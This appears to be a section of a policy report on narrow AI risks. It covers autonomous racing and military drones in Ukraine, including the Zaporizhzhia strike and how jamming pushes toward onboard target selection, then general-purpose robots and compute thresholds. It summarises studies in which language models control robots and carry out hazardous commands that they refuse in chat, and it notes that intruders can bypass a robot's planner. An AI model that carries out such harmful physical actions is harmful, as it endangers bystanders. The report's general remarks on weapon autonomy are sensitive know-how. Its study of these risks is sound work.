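The researchers also recognise that fast autonomous flight suggests offensive and defensive military uses. Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, compare the Abu Dhabi result to the victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, over human champions in 2016 and 2017, and expect it to affect the use of weaponised drones. The comparison is too strong if it implies that machines are now clearly better than human pilots, given Kim's win nine months later. But an autonomous weapon can be dangerous without beating champion pilots, who are more skilled than most drone operators.

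### Speed, radio links and copying

At its top speed, MonoRace covers about seven metres in a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person takes to react to something they see. In that time, the control network sends about 125 sets of commands to the motors. A supervisor could perhaps end a flight that was going wrong, but could not correct individual movements. Protection against a bad turn therefore has to be built into the software or come from the surroundings, such as an empty hall.

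MonoRace also flies without a radio link or satellite positioning, since all its sensing and computing are on board. Anduril's AI Grand Prix disqualifies teams that pilot their drones over a wireless connection. Jamming the control signal would not stop a hostile drone of this kind. Its own operator might also struggle to stop it remotely, because a stop command needs a working link.

The software is easy to copy. At four bytes per parameter, MonoRace's control network takes up about 40 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The file alone has limited use because the Delft team trained it for one course and one type of drone. The training method is more valuable because others can use it to produce a controller for a different course or machine. The team has published its code and data.

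The expertise needed to build such systems is also spreading. About 3,000 teams entered Anduril's contest, which offered $500,000 in prizes and the chance of a job at the company for the winner. The Czech team that reached the final included a 16-year-old programmer.

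## Have small onboard models chosen and struck targets without an operator?

Both armies in the war in Ukraine have tested drones that choose their own targets. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The evidence that software chose the drone's target is fairly strong, but nearly all of it comes from Ukraine.

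### Four functions

Both armies use simpler kinds of drone automation much more widely than software that chooses targets.

Navigation without satellites is the oldest of these capabilities. The drone finds its position by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. Russia now uses a modern version in several types of drone, and it can run on a computer the size of a credit card. The software only works out where the drone is, so somebody still has to enter the destination before launch.

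Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last stretch of flight toward a target. A pilot marks an object on the video screen, and the software keeps the drone heading for it even if the object moves or the radio link fails. The software only has to find the same object in each new video frame, so it doesn't need to classify it as a tank or a tractor. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates machine vision on Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone to mid or late 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. By August 2026, terminal guidance was the only part of an attack that either army had automated with machine vision on a large scale, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026).

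Recognition software labels objects in the camera image, such as a military truck or a person. Armies use it mainly to assist human operators. The New York Times' *Enter the Killer Robots* (2026) describes AI in Ukrainian weapons as "still in its infancy" and most useful for tasks such as helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank.

Selection means the software picks one of the objects it has recognised and attacks it without human approval. This is still experimental, but it requires little more technology than recognition. Molfar Intelligence Institute describes systems that find and classify possible targets, so a person only has to confirm the attack. It argues that existing hardware and software make it possible to attack without that confirmation.

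Even when an operator is present, they may be a weak check on the software. The institute cites work by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on the risk that operators trust a computer's recommendation more than their own judgment. The faster the software proposes targets, the less time an operator has to examine each one.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

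The drone was a Molniya, a small aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane, flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was meant to find the exact target, most likely a propane tank, having been trained to recognise such objects.

The drone failed to steer around a building near the petrol station, crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching a tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was fleeing when the drone crashed; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

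Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the tests were aimed at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets.

The weapon is commonly described as fully autonomous, as in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). If the investigators are right, nobody controlled the drone after launch. But people had already chosen the petrol station and the types of object to attack, so the software chose only among the objects it found there.

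### How strong is the evidence?

The investigators' first clue was that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. None of the drones was transmitting radio signals, either. A pilot needs live video to steer a drone into a target, so a drone that transmits nothing probably has no pilot.

The drone could also have sent its video through a fibre-optic cable. Pilots in this war fly some drones this way, and those drones need no antenna and give off no radio signal. But the investigators say the unencrypted onboard computer held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone was to recognise and attack. A pilot flying by cable would have little use for either. The investigators would also have expected to find remains of the cable.

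The computer was a small Nvidia device that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told The New York Times that it sells the product to "students, developers and startups", though not in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely. MonoRace also carried a small Nvidia computer.

Ukrainian specialists had already suspected such weapons before the fatal strike. On 1 July, five days earlier, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, reported a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian site with only a camera and a computer on board. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) says he had seen the same arrangement in an earlier Russian drone, the V2U.

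The evidence still has gaps, and almost all of it comes from officials and experts in a country at war. Nvidia confirmed the computer's identity from photographs of two other drones that had failed to explode, but this shows only that the computer was there, not what it did. Meduza notes that the article shows no wreckage from the lethal drone itself.

Accounts also differ on where the readable software came from. Kramer links it to the computer "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider describes computers from the wreckage of other drones. If it came from another drone, the case for the lethal drone depends more on resemblance. Both were the same type, flew over the same city and were equally silent. That is still decent evidence, and no other explanation fits it as well.

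Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that the computer "is the best proof" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The investigators' account gives no figure for training compute. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If its recognition model resembled the generic image detector described earlier, training would have taken around 10^18 FLOP. Even if this educated guess were a thousand times too low, the model would still be far below the EU's threshold.

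### Ukraine's own tests

Ukrainian drones may have chosen and struck targets without an operator two years earlier. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who says a swarm of ten drones was tested near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. He says the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the strikes. If his account is correct, Ukraine did this before Russia, contrary to *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026).

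The claim comes from a single person in the defence industry, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. It would also be hard to check. Gerald Mako points out in his Small Wars Journal article that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, is a better source. He told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine has not mass-produced it. Fedorov had run the ministry until a few weeks before the interview, so he was in a position to know. He is also enthusiastic about robotic weapons and named this drone among the technologies he might work on next, so he had some reason to make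 it sound promising. In August, Meduza wrote that nobody had reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. A drone that it has only tested does not contradict this, because it has not been fielded. Mako adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, which describes Ukrainian interceptor drones that steer themselves in the final stage against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Perhaps the prohibition applies only to choosing the target, which a person still does.

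The main reason to automate interceptors is that an attacker can send more targets per minute than an operator can deal with. Mistakes are also less likely to hurt bystanders when the target is an unmanned aircraft in the sky, although falling wreckage can still injure people on the ground.

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

A remotely piloted drone typically depends on satellite signals to find its position and on a radio link for video and commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Hills and buildings also block the radio link as the drone descends, so pilots often lose contact shortly before impact, when they most need it.

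Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts the link, but only if the pilot has already marked a target. If the link is cut earlier, the attacker can accept the loss of the drone, send it to fixed coordinates or let the software choose a target. Better jamming therefore makes automatic target selection more attractive.

Russia's long-range drones seem to have moved from remote control towards onboard target selection during 2026. In February, SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using, according to *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026). Russia then turned to radios that pass a signal from one drone to the next. By April, remotely controlled drones could reach Kyiv this way, Beskrestnov said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Shahed-type drones fly deeper into Ukrainian rear using relay drones* (2026). Ukraine began jamming those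 links over Kyiv as well, and in December Beskrestnov reported that drones were selecting targets with their onboard systems.

This is unlikely to make Ukraine stop jamming. Ukraine makes its own jamming equipment but has to import the most effective missiles for shooting down Shaheds, Beskrestnov said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Jamming also often makes a drone less accurate, even if it hits something else.

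The armies have other reasons to want autonomy. Drone pilots have become prime targets, so an army that needs fewer of them loses fewer people. Molfar Intelligence Institute says that a long-range weapon with neither autonomy nor a radio link can attack only objects whose coordinates are known in advance. If it could recognize and select targets, it could hunt for moving vehicles far behind the front.

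Defenders will then need countermeasures that do not depend on radio. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets, which are meant to deceive the drone's recognition software rather than cut its link to an operator.

### The strikes on Kyiv in December 2026

On 2 December, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones. The attack killed nine people and injured 47, according to the mayor, Vitali Klitschko. The New Voice of Ukraine lists four apartment buildings, an educational institution, the National Opera House and the German embassy among the places damaged.

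The next day, a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the residential district of Obolon and killed at least four people. Another drone killed one person in an apartment block on the edge of the city. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), Russia is increasingly using AI to find targets in Kyiv so that its drones can get past jamming.

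Beskrestnov says that two "domes" of jamming now protect the capital, one that blocks satellite positioning and one that disrupts drones that people steer by radio. He says the drones therefore rely on their own guidance and attack "essentially 'anywhere'". According to him, a Shahed that loses its remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel. He believes that Russia programmed the drones differently on 2 December, so that a jammed drone simply struck somewhere.

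Random damage is poor evidence that software was choosing targets, because a drone can cause it by coming down wherever it happens to be, without the recognition and selection that searching for a target requires. Beskrestnov cited the events of the day as evidence, which is much weaker than readable software from a recovered computer.

The damage also has other possible explanations. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the Ukrainian president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting the embassies of Ukraine's partners, which would mean the strikes were not random. Falling debris is another possibility. Skuratov reports that it probably caused the recent damage to the British ambassador's residence, after air defences shot down a drone.

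### Did people steer the drones?

People seem to have steered some drones into Kyiv earlier in the autumn. On 29 September, Russian forces released video of a strike on a business centre in the city. Moroziuk quotes Beskrestnov as saying that a second drone circled at nearly three kilometres, relaying the signal and filming the attack. Jammers were operating throughout the city during the attack. A source in the Ukrainian defence ministry compared the drones to the small ones that pilots fly by video at the front.

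The range of these links has roughly doubled in a year, to about 150–175 kilometres, according to a study by the Kyiv think tank KI Insights reported by dev.ua. In April, Beskrestnov gave a maximum of 220 kilometres for drones flying very high.

Remote steering therefore remains a plausible alternative explanation for some of the December strikes. Beskrestnov believes jamming now prevents it, but the September video shows a pilot getting through Kyiv's jamming at the time. A drone could also use both methods, with a pilot steering while the link works and software taking over when it fails. In Zaporizhzhia, however, the missing antennas and radio silence make remote steering unlikely.

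The timing of the raids does not establish whether the drones chose their own targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that although drones are more efficient at night, analysts think Russia attacks by day to train and calibrate autonomous systems. Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, sees the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Russia is willing to take greater risks. He says that before September, Russia rarely attacked the government and diplomatic district by day, because foreign diplomats might have died. Both explanations could be true, and daylight would also help a human pilot.

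### How well do they work?

There is no reliable public hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. Calculating one would require knowing how many drones Russia launched and what each was supposed to hit. Ukrainian investigators can count the wreckage, but they usually have to guess what the intended targets were. Some of the AI-guided drones that Russia tested exploded on impact and others stayed intact, but a fault in the explosive doesn't show how well the software worked.

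Two figures could be mistaken for hit rates. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces shoot down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 6 December 2026). At that rate, about six of the 29 drones sent on 2 December would have got through. The figure measures the performance of Ukraine's air defences, not the accuracy of the drones' software. Molfar Intelligence Institute remarks that even a 25 per cent error rate would matter little to an attacker with enough drones, but that rate is hypothetical.

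The known limits are fairly basic. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could not get around a building. Its software could look only for the types of object it was trained on, and Kushnikov calls it "a preprogrammed tool". In July 2025, Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. Tests came sooner than he suggested, but a year later Ukraine had still not put the weapon he described into mass production.

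### How civilians are harmed

If the Ukrainian account is right, people trained the software to look for propane tanks and then sent the weapon to a civilian petrol station. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia therefore did not require the software to misidentify anything. More accurate recognition does not protect civilians when the object recognised is civilian. With better steering, the weapon might have hit a tank and caused a larger explosion.

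Misidentification adds to the danger, particularly in cities, where civilian objects far outnumber military ones. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 civilian vehicles and five military ones. Its software recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian ones for military. On average, it will flag 4.5 military vehicles and ten civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. The same software would score well in a test with equal numbers of each.

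Some distinctions are also invisible to a camera. A truck may be carrying ammunition or furniture, and the label "person" covers both soldiers and students. An attacker may regard a wrong choice as the loss of a cheap drone, but the drone still explodes. If 100 drones reached a city and a quarter chose wrongly, 25 would hit the wrong kind of target.

Supporters of autonomy compare these weapons with artillery shells and unguided bombs, which cannot detect what they will hit. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should therefore be required to carry AI, because even an imperfect decision before impact is better than none. This argument is reasonable if the drone replaces a shell and its software can call off an attack, but much weaker if it replaces a piloted drone, because a pilot can see a crowd on the screen and turn away.

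Human control does not guarantee civilians' safety either. Moroziuk describes pilots near the front using small drones to stalk civilians on their way to work. Skuratov reports that United Nations monitors counted 372 civilian deaths in government-controlled Ukraine in October 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. That total covers all weapons, and there is no reason to think that drones choosing their own targets caused more than a small part of those deaths.

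### Could armed groups do this?

All the uses described here, confirmed or claimed, involve the Russian or Ukrainian armed forces and the developers who work with them. They are not evidence that any non-state group has used a drone that selects its own targets. But such an attack might be hard to recognise, because most places, unlike Ukraine, don't have specialists who collect and study wreckage after every raid.

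The computer would be easy to get, since it costs a few hundred dollars and resellers stock it. Export controls did not keep it from Russia, and a group that needed only one or two would be even harder to stop. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model of computer in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping restrictions.

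Making the whole system work is more difficult because recognition has to work together with navigation and flight control, on a real aircraft and in changing light. Russia had a large drone industry and, by Ukraine's account, had been testing in live attacks for about two months when its drone hit the wall in Zaporizhzhia. A small group would have fewer chances to learn from failure, though it might accept a much less reliable weapon.

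An armed group may also need onboard target selection less than an army does. Most cities outside war zones have no jamming comparable to Kyiv's, so a pilot could steer the drone by radio, and fixed coordinates are enough for a building. The greater attraction of autonomy may be anonymity, because police cannot trace a pilot by radio signal if the drone doesn't use one.

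## How dangerous are general-purpose robots today?

General-purpose robots, which are meant to do many different jobs in warehouses, factories or homes, can cause harm in three main ways. A robot can have an accident, obey a harmful request, or come under an intruder's control. Accidents are probably the main danger for now, because most of these robots are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. But the robots are improving quickly, and the models that control them often carry out harmful instructions.

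### How a robot is built

Many robots divide the work between layers of software. Suppose someone asks a humanoid robot to clear the table. A large language model that can also interpret images plans the steps, such as picking up the blue cup. A vision-language-action model turns each step into arm and hand movements. A low-level controller then adjusts the joints and keeps the robot upright while it reaches.

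The lower layers have to run much faster than the planner. Figure AI's Helix uses a slow vision-language model to guide a second network that runs 200 times a second (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*). A humanoid's motion controller may send commands to the joints hundreds or thousands of times a second, according to the Substack writer ameliakmichael. A robot arm bolted to a table doesn't need to balance, so its lowest layer can be simpler.

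A compute threshold may cover only the language model that plans a robot's actions, and not the models that control its movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future "orchestration layer" for Tesla's Optimus robots. The companies that train those language models may have legal duties because of the models' size. But vision-language-action models such as π0.5 are far below the EU's threshold, and balance controllers probably are too.

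The layers below the planner can control most of a robot's movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports a simulated test in which GPT-6 Astra supervised π0.5 while π0.5 controlled a two-armed robot. About 86 per cent of the control steps followed π0.5, and GPT-6 Astra generated or corrected the rest.

### What robots can do

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. They judged each task by the best available robot of any shape, excluding scripted or remotely controlled machines.

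| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
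| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Navigation is the most mature skill because small errors seldom matter. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but an error that large would make it miss a glass it was trying to grasp. Warehouse picking works because a company can design the building around the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. In contrast, robots from the company Physical Intelligence averaged about 52 per cent success on a set of difficult household challenges, including unlocking a door with a key.

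Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but this matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day or fold laundry while its owner is out. A bigger obstacle is that robots can rarely apply their skills to new objects and places. Most demonstrations involved a robot trained for one task in one setting. Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions, since Physical Intelligence's models handled unfamiliar items in homes they had not trained in.

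Later reports differ on how quickly household robots are improving. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing about 88 per cent of household tasks. But the designer of the household challenges said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as turning a key to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did such tasks without it, after people had steered them through each one many times. Both reports could be right, since a robot may be able to do a task but not reliably.

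### Language models at the controls

In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers at the AI company Anthropic, none of them roboticists, split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, took about half as long as the other.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) then had several generations of Claude and some competitors' models control a robot arm, robot dog and humanoid in simulation. In some tests, the model had to command the motors directly or write a program to do so. In others, it gave higher-level instructions to a pretrained controller, a separate network that had already learned to move the robot.

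In the arm tests, the models had to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Without a pretrained controller, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The best performer, Claude Mythos Preview, improved from 6 to 32 per cent on a subset of ten tasks when it had a simple pointing tool that identified the object at a chosen spot and gave its distance.

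Every language model did better when a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct suggested the movements, but MolmoAct did better still by itself because the language models often overrode good suggestions. The exception was three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, where the strongest language models helped it somewhat.

Legged robots were much harder to control without a pretrained controller. Several models wrote programs that balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds, the full length of the test, but none got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 commands a second, whereas the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while each model generated its next command, so the results show what a much faster model could do.

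When a pretrained controller handled the robot dog's walking, Claude Mythos Preview only had to choose speed and direction, and it scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. It could complete simple tasks but struggled to keep track of the robot's position. A language model can therefore be far more capable in a complete robot than tests of the model alone suggest.

### Could robots improve suddenly?

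Most robotics companies train their own models on their own data, and new language models have made little difference to them. In an August 2026 essay, ameliakmichael explains that a small vision-language model is already good enough to recognise objects and understand commands, so a better one doesn't make a robot move better. But an advanced enough language model might control robots itself or find better ways to train them, such as building much more realistic simulations or working out from ordinary videos which movements a robot should make.

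Those methods could bypass the slow work of collecting robot data, and progress might then be much faster than past trends in robotics suggest. The essay also gives two reasons to doubt this: robots may need real-world data that no language model can infer, and AI coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics.

A capable language model could also quickly be put in control of existing robots. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares such a model to a puppeteer controlling robots over the internet. Most robots today run software customised for their own hardware, so making them more intelligent takes deliberate engineering. If a language model in a data centre could control many kinds of robot, a software update might be enough to do this. Isola thinks slow responses and poor reliability are still obstacles, but they can probably be overcome.

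GPT-6 Astra's results, published in September, support the idea of a sudden jump. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, running each task 50 times. It succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time without any robot-specific training. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time, and the best of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard succeeded 19.3 per cent of the time.

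GPT-6 Astra was much weaker on tasks requiring precision than its overall score suggests, succeeding 4 per cent of the time, against 16.8 per cent for the leading robot model. The comparison also somewhat favoured GPT-6 Astra because, unlike the robot models, it received written descriptions of the tasks and how they were scored.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls and capping a pen. Models had up to 40 actions per attempt and received partial credit. The best averaged 45 to 48 per cent. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled about every 54 days and the lowest cost per completed step fell by a factor of 6.2.

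The doubling time is a poor basis for a long forecast because it is based on only four months of results, and a score of 48 per cent can double only once. The models seldom finished whole tasks, although the five strongest stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of attempts. Leet and colleagues found that the models usually identified the right next step but ran out of actions or made a mistake they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

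### Accidents

Robots' unreliability limits deliberate misuse because an attacker usually needs a whole plan to work. If a task has ten steps and a robot succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task only about 35 per cent of the time. A person would be faster and more dependable. Unreliability offers less protection if the harm takes only one easy movement, or if the attacker can keep trying.

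The same failures make accidents more likely, because a robot that fails is often still moving. Zhang and colleagues began testing GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt. In Berman and colleagues' tests with a real robot dog, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged towards the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small trash can but misjudged its position, so the robot walked into it, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

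Making robots more reliable will not necessarily reduce the number of accidents, because companies will use more robots and put them closer to people. A warehouse robot that handles 1,000 items a day and succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time still fails about once a day. Most of its failures only mean a dropped item, but the consequences depend on the machine, and Rivière and Denain note that mining companies already use thousands of self-driving haul trucks.

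Robots were injuring people long before the current generation of AI models. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* summarises a US workplace-safety record from February 2019. A worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door behind them. The robot arm then struck the worker, who needed hospital treatment. The summary does not mention AI, and most industrial arms simply repeat programmed movements.

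A robot does not need a large model or much skill to injure somebody, and delivery robots have already led to lawsuits. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in autumn 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also reports that a New Jersey man plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, alleging that a robot hit him as he rode his bicycle. Both accounts are allegations, and two cases cannot show how often such robots hurt people.

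Robots are commonly kept away from people for safety. Amazon's Vulcan, which Rivière and Denain consider one of the most capable warehouse robots, works in an area without people. This separation is impossible in a home and inconvenient in many workplaces. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry.

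### Harmful orders

Language models often refuse to explain how to hurt someone, but they are much less likely to refuse when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) gave seven leading models five harmful instructions. One was to stab a baby doll. The others sounded more ordinary, such as putting a can (which held compressed air) on a burner, or putting a lithium battery pack in water.

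The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but 19 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot through its cameras and grippers. The second rate barely changed when they were told what the objects were. Sun and colleagues then ran 864 trials on a real robot. The models refused 18 per cent of the time when they chose positions for the grippers and 41 per cent when they set the angles of the joints, though only three of the six models controlled the joints this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused nothing on the real robot.

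The models often failed to apply their knowledge to what they saw. They agreed to heat the can in 174 real-robot runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models warned of those dangers in writing. Many refusals to stab the doll depended on doubt about whether it was a real infant. The study has only five tasks, each with one wording, so the exact percentages may not apply more widely. The change in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is still worrying, even though stabbing a doll is not harmful in itself.

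*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of more ordinary dangers, with 91 simulated hazardous household scenes based on safety standards and insurance surveys. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them all. A program checks whether the robot causes the dangerous situation, such as the door hitting the cat.

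Ten of the twelve language models recognised more than 87 per cent of the instructions as risky when asked directly. But when they controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70 per cent of the time. Across all twelve, the models refused in 27 per cent of trials, failed for other reasons in 35 per cent and caused the harm in 37 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caused harm most often, in 70 per cent of trials.

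In about half of the harmful trials, the model never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. Poisoning scenes had the highest rate of harm, at 61 per cent. They only required the robot to put something like a closed medicine bottle near food or within a baby's reach, which is easy and does not look violent. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings reduced the overall rate of harm from 37 to 30 per cent. This suggests that the models cause some of the harm because they fail to account for danger while acting, which may be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

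Vision-language-action models have even less protection. They learn by imitating demonstrations of successful tasks, so their usual training doesn't teach them to refuse. Chang and colleagues tested eight of these models and counted staying still as a refusal. Only one ever refused, in 4 per cent of its trials. The models caused relatively little harm, mainly because they could not do the tasks. After extra training on harmless tasks with similar objects, the model π0.5 caused harm in 35 per cent of trials, up from 19 per cent.

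*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern by pairing safe tasks with dangerous ones that needed almost identical movements, such as putting a battery pack on a tray and putting it on a cooktop. Four robot models trained only on the safe versions also got better at the dangerous ones. Tests on a real robot arm confirmed the problem. A low rate of harm today may therefore be weak evidence of how a more skilled version of the same robot will behave.

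Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. A separate vision-language model that checked the robot's actions missed some hazards. Training the robot on examples of refusal worked poorly when safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike, because the robot learned superficial patterns. Other researchers have defeated the safeguards on language-controlled robots.

### Intruders

An intruder may be able to bypass a robot's planner by sending commands directly to the layers below it. The planner then offers no protection, even if it reliably refuses harmful requests. A vision-language-action model would almost never refuse, and a low-level controller has no information about a movement's purpose.

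Unreliable AI may not limit an intruder, because some robots let people take over remotely when the software gets stuck. Rivière and Denain report that Loki Robotics' cleaning robots, which have worked in offices and on campuses, needed this help in many unusual situations. An intruder who gained access to the remote connection could steer the robot using their own judgment, and would be limited mainly by the robot's hardware and the quality of the link.

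Connecting more robots to language models over the internet would give intruders more ways to break in. Isola points out that a robot used this way has to send its sensor data to the model and accept motor commands in return. Users would presumably have to permit this, but hackers might be able to exploit the connection. If many robots share the same security flaw, an intruder might gain control of all of them.

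## Would a lower compute threshold or a capability test catch these models?

A lower compute threshold would cover more robot models, but one low enough to cover the small vision and control models in drones would also cover most ordinary machine learning. A capability test would measure what a model can do, which is closer to what regulators care about. But regulators would still need some way to decide which models to test, and developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it.

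### Lowering the threshold

The table shows some of the models that a compute threshold would add at four levels if a legislature applied it to every AI model, whether general-purpose or narrow. The figures for robot and language models come from Epoch AI. Those for the image detector and for MonoRace, the Delft racing drone, are the rough estimates from earlier sections. RoboCat and Octo are research models for robot arms.

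| Threshold (FLOP) | Robot and drone models added | Still missed | Other models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | RT-2, GR00T-N1, OpenVLA | Helix, π0.5 | GPT-3, a language model from 2020 |
| 10^22 | Helix, π0.5 | RoboCat, Octo | OpenAI Five, which plays a video game |
| 10^20 | RoboCat, Octo | A small image detector | GPT-2, a language model from 2019 |
| 10^18 | A small image detector | MonoRace's gate detector | Recommendation engines for advertising |

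A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23, and OpenVLA, at 1.1 × 10^23. It would miss Helix, at 8.8 × 10^22, and π0.5, at 6.1 × 10^22. Nothing suggests that OpenVLA is more dangerous than Helix, and the estimates may be off by much more than the difference between them. The result also depends on counting the compute used to train the robots' backbones, without which almost none of these models would reach 10^23.

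A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would catch Helix and π0.5. To catch a small image detector, the legislature would have to lower it to about 10^18 FLOP, which a single Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed performs in under an hour. The law would then cover many student projects and a lot of routine commercial software. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates that training a recommendation engine once on a standard advertising data set takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. A threshold of 10^18 FLOP would still miss MonoRace's gate detector, which took roughly 10^16 FLOP to train.

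Regulators would also have to keep lowering the threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halved every nine months. At that rate, developers would need only a tenth as much compute after two and a half years, so a threshold that just covers a detector today would soon miss new detectors that are equally good.

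### How many models would qualify?

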